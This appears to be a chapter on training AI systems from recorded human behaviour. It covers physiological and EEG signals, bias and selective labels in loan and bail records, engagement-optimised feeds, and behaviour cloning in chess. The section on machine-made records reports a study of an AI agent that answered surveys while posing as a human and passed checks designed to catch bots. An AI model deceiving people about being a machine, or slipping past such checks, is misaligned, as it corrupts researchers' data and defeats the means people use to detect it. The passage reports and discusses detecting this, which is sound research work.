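Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes finding their way through a virtual maze with a pulse sensor on one finger. When a person is frightened, the body diverts blood away from the fingers and the pulse wave becomes smaller. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen. A second system then learned to drive by trial and error, with this reward:

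total reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse size

The task reward was for speed, distance travelled or reaching a goal, minus ten points for a crash. The weight w balances doing the task against staying calm.

With w at about 0.25, the car learned faster than with the task reward alone and generally drove for longer before crashing. When w was zero, it stayed safe by hardly moving. To check whether the network had merely learned to measure the distance to the wall, McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with a reward for keeping away from walls. The car then did worse on the speed task.

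The weak point is the pulse prediction. The main results use the network trained on one man's pulse, which had a typical error of 0.19, the largest of the four. Random guesses did worse, with an error of 0.34. But if those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the figures imply that guessing 0.5 every time would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. The network's output clearly helped the car learn, but it is less clear how much of that help came from the man's pulse.

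### How the order of pictures produced a misleading result

Such doubts proved serious for a much-cited EEG experiment. In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with about 83% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people had each looked at 2,000 pictures for half a second per picture, and all 50 pictures of each kind were shown in a single block.

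EEG drifts over time as people tire and electrodes shift, so recordings made within the same half-minute resemble each other whatever is on the screen. The network's training and test pictures came from the same blocks, so it could score well by recognising the block, without detecting anything about the object.

Li and colleagues tested this in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021), and the method failed when they showed the different kinds of picture in random order. They also found that the image classifier Spampinato's group had built using the EEG data worked at least as well when random numbers replaced that data.

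Spampinato's group replied that drift had contributed little. With other methods, they still reached about 50% accuracy on the original data, but were near chance on recordings of the blank screen between blocks. A later experiment by Ahmed and colleagues (2021) is strong evidence against their position. It used 40,000 presentations in random order to a single person, 20 times as many as before, and accuracy was only marginally above chance. If EEG normally carried enough information for 50% accuracy, a dataset that large should have shown it. Donoso cites the 2017 experiment as foundational without mentioning the dispute.

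To catch this error, researchers can present the conditions in random order and test the model on blocks or sessions left out of training. The same problem could easily arise in a car. If a driver wears the EEG cap on motorways every morning and in town every afternoon, a model may learn to recognise the time of day.

Another control is to shuffle the recordings between trials, pairing each situation with a real recording from the wrong moment, and retrain the model. If it improves just as much, the improvement did not come from the content of the recordings. Extra targets can help just by making it harder for a model to memorise its training data. Pani and colleagues' uniform and central targets address part of this concern, but shuffled gaze would be a stricter test because it keeps the operators' general habits of looking. McDuff and Kapoor could have trained their network on shuffled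 pulses.

But shuffling would not have exposed the error in the 2017 experiment, so a developer needs both controls. Mixing recordings across the whole session breaks their link with both the block and the object, so accuracy falls to chance whichever link the classifier was using.

### A wearable rig and two proposals

Most of these experiments record one or two signals during a narrow task. Barcari, Gamez and Grig (2024), in *Recording First-person Experiences to Build a New Type of Foundation Model*, built a rig to record many at once in daily life. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The wearer carries a laptop in a backpack and wears a 14-electrode EEG headset and a small computer around the neck with a camera, a microphone and a skin-conductance sensor. At random intervals a tone sounds, and the wearer describes what was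 going through their mind. The rig takes one picture a second instead of recording video, and produces about 40 GB in a 16-hour day.

A trial on a university campus showed that the equipment could record, process and store data in real time. In a second test, one person wearing the rig looked at emotionally charged pictures for 20 seconds each. Barcari and colleagues combined the headset software's scores for excitement and stress, and plotted the result beside average ratings from an earlier study of 2,716 people. They present this comparison only as an illustration, and data from one person could not support a much stronger claim.

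They did not train a model, so their hypothesis that bodily signals would make a copy of a person more faithful remains untested. They estimate that about 50 days of one wearer's data in text form would match the 40 GB used to train GPT-2, an early language model. But by their own figures, more than half of that text would be EEG readings and less than a thousandth would be transcribed speech. The rig also blurs every face, even those of the wearer's family.

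The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had made a broader case in *WBE and DRL* (2018), crediting the idea to a Reddit user. Gwern proposed using recordings from many people to guide the training of an ordinary network, a middle way between the two approaches usually discussed for building artificial brains, training a network from scratch and scanning a whole brain in detail. For example, a network might learn to treat two pictures as similar when they produce similar brain activity. The method could be most useful for judgements that people make easily but explain badly, such as whether something is fair or feels safe. Gwern expected cheap eye tracking in virtual-reality headsets and better brain imaging to supply the data.

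Gwern conceded that such methods did not necessarily beat others at any task, and suspected that a simpler approach with much more data would usually work. So far, this has largely been true for language models. The robot experiments support the argument for using gaze, but the wider claim that brain recordings could reveal how people generalise is still a conjecture.

Donoso's January 2026 paper applies the idea to foundation models. Its premise is that everything people write or do comes from brain activity, so recordings of that activity may contain hesitations, doubts and rejected alternatives that never reach the page. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, proposes two methods. In *reinforcement learning from human brain*, people would judge a model's answers while equipment records their brains, and training would raise this score:

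score = r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is the usual reward, fitted to people's stated preferences. The only new term contains B, a signal from brain regions involved in judging value, weighted by α. The last term, weighted by β, keeps the model π close to the model it started from, π₀.

*Chain of thought from human brain* proposes something similar for reasoning. Equipment would record people as they work through a problem, and signs of doubt would count against the next step in the model's reasoning.

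Donoso presents both methods as theory and reports no results for either. The smaller studies he cites do have results, including one from 2026 that used EEG to align image generation with people's preferences. In practice, training scores huge numbers of answers for which no recordings exist, so a second model would have to predict B. The quality of that prediction would matter as much as it did for the simulated car. Activity in a brain region is also an uncertain guide to what the person is thinking.

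### Whether hands and speech carry more

Gwern's *‘brain imitation learning’ directory* lists a 2026 piece by Strasser whose title states an objection: *Even Perfect Decoder-Only BCIs Will Have Less Signal and Precision Than Motor Channels (HANDS)*. A decoder-only BCI (brain-computer interface) reads the brain without stimulating it.

The objection is convincing for recording actions, at least with today's equipment. A keyboard log records exactly which key somebody pressed, whereas EEG could barely distinguish 40 kinds of picture after 40,000 presentations. Even the success of gaze recording fits the objection, since people move their eyes with muscles, as they do their hands.

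Training data can still be useful if they add even a little information that the actions leave out. The driver's pulse may reveal a near miss that doesn't show in the steering. Donoso cites a helpful test from Mineault and colleagues (2025), who suggest that brain data are worth having when they cost less than behavioural data or when behaviour cannot reveal the information. Gaze data often meet this test, because people can't describe hundreds of glances a minute. EEG is harder to justify, since a developer can ask a driver whether he was frightened. A fair trial would compare brain recordings with more demonstrations or better questions for the same money, and none of the experiments above did this.

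### Legal protection of neural data

At least four US states have laws that specifically mention neural data, with different coverage. California's 2024 amendment to its consumer privacy law covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. The amendment clearly covers EEG and probably doesn't cover gaze, while pulse and skin conductance are debatable. Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system. Colorado's applies only if a company uses or intends to use the data to identify someone, and training a policy may not involve that. Montana added neurotechnology data to its law on genetic privacy.

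California's privacy law covers employees, but Colorado's and Connecticut's exclude people acting as employees. If a Colorado employer put EEG headsets on its staff, much as Meta put recording software on its employees' laptops, the state's neural-data rules might not apply.

European data protection law has no separate category for neural data, but it gives brain recordings the stricter protection of health data if they reveal something about a person's health. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as pulse, except for medical or safety reasons. UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

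Chile went further than most countries in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data of a former senator who had used one of the company's products. Emotiv also makes the headset in Barcari and colleagues' rig.

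## Checking recorded decisions for bias

Recordings that include gaze and pulse data can still be unrepresentative, so the developer has to check them for *bias*, a systematic difference between the recorded behaviour and the behaviour the system should learn. Bias can enter at five points.

| Source of bias | Example | Sign in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who take part | Patient drivers volunteer more often than impatient ones | Ages, jobs or regions differ from those of the wider population | Compare the participants with census figures, and those who quit with those who stay |
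| The situations they meet | Almost nobody brakes on ice | Few examples of something the system will face | List such situations in advance and count the examples of each |
| Information the recording lacks | A loan officer's impression of an applicant | Different actions in situations that look identical | Ask a second person to decide from the recording alone |
| The presence of an audience | A driver checks the mirror more often on camera | Behaviour changes over the first weeks | Compare with a log that exists anyway, such as the car's own speed data |
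| Errors in the decisions | A judge jails low-risk defendants and releases high-risk ones | Similar cases end differently depending on the judge or the day | Give several people the same case, and compare decisions with results |

A sign of possible bias in recorded decisions is rarely enough to identify the cause. If two loan officers treat similar applicants differently, one may have noticed something that isn't on the form, have stricter standards, or have an unusual aim.

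Counting situations also takes care, because a long record can leave some out entirely. If a driver slows down before every bend and never skids, even 10,000 hours of his driving won't show how to recover from a skid.

The effect of an audience is easier to measure with an experiment. With the drivers' consent, a developer could fit speed loggers to 200 cars and add cameras to 100 of them, chosen at random. If the drivers with cameras brake hard less often than those without, the cameras have probably changed how they drive. The loggers may also have affected the driving, but the developer cannot tell from this comparison because all 200 cars have them.

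### Loans whose outcome nobody knows

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income, debts and past payments, and 200 applicants fall into the same narrow band of scores. The loan officers also meet these applicants, and they approve the 100 who seem reliable. Of these, 90 repay. Of the 100 they refuse, 50 would have repaid, but the bank never finds this out. Its records therefore show a repayment rate of 90% for the band, while the true rate is (90 + 50) / 200, or 70%.

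The gap comes from the officers' impression, which affects who gets a loan and also predicts repayment fairly well. The records contain the score but not the impression, so the approved applicants look typical of the band when they are the half more likely to repay. If the officers had picked 100 applicants at random, about 70 would have repaid and the records would have been roughly right.

Outcomes are called *selective labels* when they are known only for cases where people chose a certain action. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem in symbols. A model trained on the bank's records estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability of repayment (Y) given the score (X) and approval (D = 1). The bank needs P(Y | X), the probability for anyone with that score. If the bank relied on its records and approved everyone in the band, it would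 expect 20 defaults and get 60.

An imitator would also lack the officers' impression, but it would make a different mistake. It needs only the decisions, which the bank has for all 200 applicants, and it would learn that officers approve half of the band. If it then approved half at random, about 70 of its 100 borrowers would repay, compared with 90 of the officers' 100. Medical records can cause similar problems when they leave out doctors' sense of how ill a patient is.

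Without further assumptions, the bank knows only that the true rate is between 45%, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 95%, if all would have. Assuming that refused applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones lowers the upper limit to 90%, and assuming that they are at least half as likely raises the lower limit to 67.5%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for this situation, where something missing from the records affects both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that the records explain who was selected and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

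The most direct remedy is for the bank to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it lends to 20 of them and ten repay, it can estimate a repayment rate of 50% for this group and 70% for the whole band. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the band runs from about 59% to 81%. The bank also loses money on the ten loans that default.

The bank can get a cheaper estimate by comparing loan officers, if it assigns applicants to them at random. Suppose strict officers approve 50% of applicants in the band, and 90% of those borrowers repay. Lenient officers approve 80%, and 78% of their borrowers repay. The repayment rate then falls by four percentage points for every ten-point rise in the approval rate. A straight line through these figures gives a repayment rate of 70% at full approval, but the last part of the line is a guess because no officer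 approves everybody.

Agreement between experts can also substitute for missing outcomes. If several officers would all refuse an applicant, the bank can treat that applicant as a likely default. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested an approach of this kind in simulations with different kinds of shared human bias, and used calls to a child maltreatment hotline as its real-world case. The approach performed best in every simulation except its known failure mode. Agreement can mislead, however. In the loan example, if every officer would refuse the same 100 applicants and the bank counted them all as defaults, its estimate would drop to 45%, further from the truth than the original 90%.

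### The New York bail study

Bail decisions create the same gap. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that judges decide whether to release defendants by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge often sets a bail amount, which the defendant may or may not pay. A record of somebody in jail may therefore reflect the defendant's inability to pay as much as the judge's opinion.

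In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, and compared its ranking of defendants by risk with the judges' decisions. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%. In a simulation, following the model's ranking reduced what the study calls crime, chiefly failure to appear, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

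These estimates require outcomes for defendants the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled them in using released defendants with similar records, but this method ignores anything else the judges noticed. They then used differences in leniency between judges as a check. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants because cases go largely to whichever judge is on duty.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 out of a comparable 100. The court knows how all 90 of the lenient judge's released defendants behaved, so the model can select ten more to jail from that group, and the researchers can count the failures to appear among the remaining 80. If 12 fail to appear, compared with 16 of the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better at the same release rate. This comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would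 have done. The real model also did better than the stricter judges in this kind of comparison.

The check cannot test the release of defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, so part of the simulated gain still depends on the filled-in outcomes. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at spotting risks outside the records. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method "heuristic" and instead treats differences between decision-makers as a statistical instrument, something that affects the outcome only through the decision.

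A more basic objection is that judges may care about things other than risk. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because jail would leave her children alone has not necessarily misjudged her risk. Kleinberg and colleagues found that violent crime and other types of crime also fell in their simulations, and that racial disparities could shrink at the same time. This answers part of the objection, but they could not test aims that the data did not reflect.

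Rambachan's later estimate is more modest. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he concludes that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The rest may or may not predict well. This is still strong evidence that a model trained to copy judges will learn some things that are wrong.

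Differences in leniency can also show whether judges treat groups differently. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* looks at white and Black defendants on the borderline, whom a lenient judge would release and a slightly stricter one would jail. If judges hold both groups to the same standard, borderline defendants from each group should misbehave equally often after release. A higher rate among the white defendants would mean that judges tolerate more risk from them. The test requires leniency to vary smoothly from judge to judge, because if the gaps between judges were large, many of the defendants compared would not be borderline.

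### Behaviour that people regret

A system can learn the wrong lesson even from a complete recording of a representative group, because people often do things they would rather not do. The simulator drivers who thought their own driving too aggressive are one example. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes another, a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be doing the guest a disservice, although refilling the salad would be fine.

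Their model applies this to a user scrolling through posts. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the current post, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. A post is worth v on average to the reflective side, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each post, the reflective side is still interested with probability q. But with probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

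A session then has two parts. The user views 1/(1 − q) posts on average before losing interest, and a further p/(1 − p) posts on impulse. The second part brings no benefit and uses up time worth W per post. For a user who chooses to visit at all, this gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

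| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Somewhat tempting | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| Very tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length records 20 posts in both the second and last rows, although the user gains a lot in one case and nothing in the other. If p rises any further, the user's reflective side expects a loss from visiting, and the user quits the platform. Temptation isn't always harmful in the model, since content can become more tempting and more worthwhile together, which benefits the user up to a point.

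The platform in this model aims to make its users happy. It harms them by treating what they do as what they want, and an imitator trained on their clicks would do the same. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the preferences of a user's reflective side as genuine. This is a philosophical choice that someone who enjoys an idle hour of scrolling might reject.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a gap on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranking relied on predictions of behaviour such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet.

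Participants judged the ranked tweets to be angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets typically vary). The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Participants felt slightly worse about those opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. They did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected.

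Milli and colleagues then reordered the collected tweets by whether participants said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, though it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Survey answers are also imperfect, because people may claim more high-minded tastes than they have. The participants were Chrome users from a crowd-working site, so the first row of the table of biases applies to this study too.

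Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined which kinds of behaviour are responsible. They surveyed 715 US users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. In the following table, a positive correlation means that people's own values tended to match those in the posts.

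| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Answered with a reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by X's ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People often reply to posts because they disagree with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This may explain why the ranking promotes posts that clash with people's values, though Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. The evidence on replies is also limited, since only about 65 of the 149 participants' 961 usable actions were replies.

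A developer can reduce this bias by choosing which actions to copy and by asking some of the people afterwards whether they would do the same again.

### How language models acquire human biases

Language models also make some of the errors psychologists have found in people. For instance, they may prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. A developer might hope to remove such biases by cleaning the example answers used in the later stages of training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether the biases come from those answers or from pretraining, the earlier training on huge amounts of text.

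The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own set of example answers, and trained each model on each set separately, using three random seeds per combination. They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and to a slanted version of it. For example, one slanted version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74% for some purpose, then asks how much it would allocate. Scores range from 1, the strongest possible bias in the expected direction, to −1, the strongest in the opposite direction.

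Models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their example answers. Versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, supported this result. Changing the random seed made a small difference.

The biases were nevertheless hard to see before the later training. One test measured whether models accept valid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original training on example answers, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Finding no bias in a pretrained model therefore doesn't rule out bias after later training.

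The experiment doesn't show that the models copied these errors from people. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in the text they learned from, and either difference could produce different biases. Both models are also small by 2026 standards. To attribute the biases to human text, researchers would have to pretrain the same design on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

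### "Human" records made partly by machines

Developers increasingly have to ask whether a person produced the recorded behaviour at all. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answered surveys as if it were a human participant. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, and also got past logic puzzles and questions designed to catch machines by asking for something people usually can't do. Consistent, sensible answers are therefore no longer good evidence that a person gave them.

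Westwood showed what an agent can do, but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* reports on a newer study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Prolific employees also co-wrote that study, but Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who studies survey data integrity, called it "rigorous".

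Pinzón considers coordinated fraud by people the broader problem. This fits an earlier finding by Litman, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and were answering surveys for money. A test for bots would have let them through, although they weren't the people the researchers thought they were recording.

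Real participants may also use language models to write their answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, studied this practice and linked it to greater similarity between answers. An imitator trained on such answers would learn a narrower range of opinions than people hold. Warning signs include many answers with similar wording and long passages pasted in all at once. A developer can compare suspect answers with ones that people write under supervision.

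The machine's influence can be harder to spot when a person makes the final decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 50%, perhaps because judges could cite the recommendation if a released defendant later committed a violent crime. A model trained to imitate these decisions would partly imitate the algorithm, so the court's records should include any recommendation the judge saw.

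### Which remedies work

*Reweighting* corrects for differences between the participants and the wider population, as long as the developer has measured those differences. Suppose 800 of 1,000 recorded drivers are young and 200 are older, while the real population is evenly split. If 40% of the young drivers wait for a cyclist and 80% of the older ones do, the unweighted average is 48%. Counting each young driver as 0.625 of a person and each older one as 2.5 gives the correct figure of 60%. Reweighting also lowers precision, here to that of a sample of 640 drivers. If the volunteers are more patient than other drivers of the same age, reweighting by age won't correct for that.

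Recruiting volunteers from places or jobs that the collection lacks can add missing situations, but recruiting another thousand in the same way would mostly repeat the original bias. Adding more people also doesn't help with information that none of the recordings contain.

Random assignment separates causes that ordinary records mix together. Assigning cameras at random measures the effect of being watched, and assigning applicants to loan officers at random separates the officers' leniency from the quality of their applicants. The best remedy for selective labels is to approve a random sample of the applicants who would otherwise be refused, because this supplies the missing outcomes. A court can't ethically jail people at random, so it has to rely on differences between judges.

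Second opinions work well against inconsistency. Mullainathan describes judges who treat similar cases differently from one day to the next, and averaging several independent opinions cancels out much of this variation. If each opinion has a systematic error b and a random error with variance σ², the average of k opinions has:

expected squared error = b² + σ²/k

Suppose reviewers estimate an applicant's chance of repaying with a shared systematic error of 10 percentage points and a random error of 20. A single reviewer is typically off by about 22 points, the average of four reviewers by about 14, and the average of 100 by just over 10. Adding more reviewers cannot reduce the error below 10 points.

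Reweighting and extra participants don't remove an error that everybody shares, including the reviewers, and second opinions make it look correct. A randomised trial can expose the error only if the result can be measured independently, such as whether a loan was repaid. If everyone agrees that a certain accent sounds untrustworthy, and the result is measured by their own ratings of trustworthiness, the recorded decisions contain nothing that would reveal the mistake.

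## Training a system to copy recorded decisions

Once the developer has checked the recordings for bias, training can begin. For behaviour cloning, the developer has to choose the model's input, the form of its predictions, how to score them, and which recordings to keep back for testing.

### Inputs, actions and the loss

The input should contain whatever the person was acting on, which can include earlier events. In chess, the best move depends almost entirely on the current position, but people follow plans, and their earlier moves can reveal those plans. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) found that adding the last six moves by each player made its model about three percentage points more accurate. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found a large gain from adding the seven previous positions and no significant further gain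 from adding 31. Extra input can also do harm, as when a driving model learns to brake whenever the dashboard brake light comes on.

The developer can represent an action as a number, such as a steering angle, or as one item on a list of options. Chess moves already form such a list. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess system that gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves and treats resigning as an additional move. For driving, the developer has to choose the options. If they are only "brake" and "don't brake", the system can't learn how hard to brake. If they include thousands of pedal pressures, there will be few examples of each.

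Training then adjusts the model to minimise the sum of −log π(a|s) over all recorded decisions. Suppose a driver waits for a cyclist at two junctions and goes ahead at a third. The table compares two policies, using invented probabilities.

| Recorded choice | Probability under policy A | Loss | Probability under policy B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Waited | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
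| Went | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Total | | 2.23 | | 1.50 |

Both policies favoured the driver's actual choice at two of the three junctions. Policy A has the higher loss mainly because it was more confident when it was wrong. The total also shows the probability each policy assigns to the whole record, which is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.11, for A and 0.22 for B.

This loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often people take each action. If drivers wait in 70% of identical situations, the average loss is 0.61 for a policy that gives waiting a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. A wrong label can distort training, because a recorded action that the policy gave a probability of 0.001 adds more to the loss than 60 correct predictions at 0.9. A low loss also doesn't mean that the driver was right. The mathematical analysis in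 *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures how far the copy falls short of the demonstrator, who need not perform well.

### Testing on new decisions and new people

If the developer sets aside single decisions at random, the test may be far too easy because, as in the 2017 EEG experiment, it would contain recordings made moments before or after those used in training. Setting aside whole trips prevents this, but the same drivers still appear in both sets, and people have recognisable habits. Maia Chess, the website of a research project at the University of Toronto, describes a model that can identify chess players from their moves alone.

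To measure how well the model predicts people who aren't in its training data, the developer has to set aside every recording of some people. With 1,000 recorded drivers, the test set could contain all the trips of 100 drivers and the last month of the other 900. If the model does much better on the 900, it has partly learned their individual habits. That is fine if the model is meant to copy one volunteer, but not if it will drive a car that anybody can buy. Splitting the recordings only by date can leave the same person in both the training and test sets. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a model to predict serious mistakes on games up to September 2019 and tested it on games from October, so a regular player could have appeared in both.

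### When the average of two good actions is a bad one

Suppose a tree stands in the middle of a track. Half the recorded drivers steer 10 degrees to the left to avoid it, and the other half steer 10 degrees to the right. A developer trains a model to output one steering angle, x, and scores it by the squared difference from the recorded angle. The average loss is:

½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100

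The loss is smallest when x is zero, which takes the car straight into the tree. Steering safely to either side gives a loss of 200, twice the loss for hitting the tree.

The remedy is to predict a probability for each of several angles. The log loss is then smallest when left and right each get half of the probability and straight ahead gets none, so the car passes the tree whichever side it picks. The model's output must also allow more than one peak, as a list of options or a mixture of bell curves does. If the model can only output a single bell curve, the curve with the smallest log loss is still centred on the tree.

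A car that sets its steering angle ten times a second can also alternate between left and right and keep driving towards the tree. If the model predicts a second or two of steering at once, the car is more likely to keep to one side. Even then, small errors can build up over many steps.

Averaging can affect less dangerous predictions too. Allie is trained with squared error to predict how long a person would think about a move. If half the players reply after one second and half after nine, the prediction with the lowest squared error is five seconds, even though no player took five seconds.

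### Copying one person or many

A policy can match how often people make each decision and still behave like none of them. Suppose half the drivers wait for every cyclist and the other half never wait. A policy trained on all of them would wait with a probability of 0.5 each time. On a drive with ten junctions and a cyclist at each, it would wait at all ten about once in a thousand drives, whereas half the real drivers always would.

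The developer can avoid this by giving the model a label for the driver, k, so that it learns π(a|s, k). The policy can then assign waiting a probability of 1 for one driver and 0 for another, and the average loss falls from 0.69 to zero. If the driver is unknown, recent behaviour can partly replace the label, since a driver who waited at the last three junctions will probably wait at the next.

Copying an individual used to require a lot of data. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a system for predicting the moves of strong players, reports that further training on one person's chess games raised accuracy by four to five percentage points but required at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, can start from about 20 games because it first compares the new player with players whose style it has already learned.

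Conditioning on skill needs less data from each person, because players of similar strength share a label. But it still groups cautious players with reckless ones of equal strength.

### Chess models that predict human moves

Lichess, a free chess website, has recorded over a billion games along with the players' ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. In 2020 the average rating was 1525, and a tenth of players were above 2000.

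McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used these games to train nine models, called Maia, to predict the next human move. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one band of 100 rating points. The lowest band started at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The networks were based on those of Leela, an engine that learns to win by playing against itself. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play in 12 million games, so a lack of data does not explain why Maia played like an amateur. It played that way because it was trained to predict human moves rather than to win.

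Each of the nine test sets had about 500,000 positions. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, matched the human player's move 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela did so at most 46% of the time. The Maia models reached 50.8% to 52.9% on the players they predicted best, who were usually close in rating to the players they had learned from.

Making a chess engine weaker doesn't make it play more like a weak human. Chess websites usually weaken Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it looks, but its stronger versions were generally better than its weaker ones at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including players they would easily beat. Letting Maia, which was trained to predict human moves, look ahead lowered its accuracy by five to ten percentage points.

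In *Maia-2* (2024), a single model replaced the nine and took the players' ratings as input. Allie and the latest version, Maia-3, represent a rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a very weak player and one for a very strong one. In Maia-3, a player rated k gets this blend:

e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A rating of 1500 is therefore treated as 70% weak and 30% strong, and 1510 is treated almost the same way, so the model can learn about one rating from games played at nearby ratings.

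Monroe and colleagues compared the systems on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes.

| System | Adjustable numbers in the model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie, looking ahead | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie, without looking ahead | 355 million | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
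| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia, using the model nearest in rating | 92 million | 51.6% |

*CHSM8* (2026), a later paper on chess models that follow written instructions about style, still names Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. The comparison may slightly favour Maia-3 and Allie, because both learned only from blitz games. It also leaves out the opening, which players often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish's 41% comes from the older test, so the gap between Stockfish and Maia-3 is approximate.

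The type of network explains little of the difference between systems that predict people's moves and systems that beat people. Monroe and colleagues trained the same design on games Leela had played against itself. The resulting network raised Leela's strength by more than 100 rating points and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

A copy of a weak player may also contain more knowledge than its moves suggest. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They tested whether they could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal numbers. They could do so with about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating.

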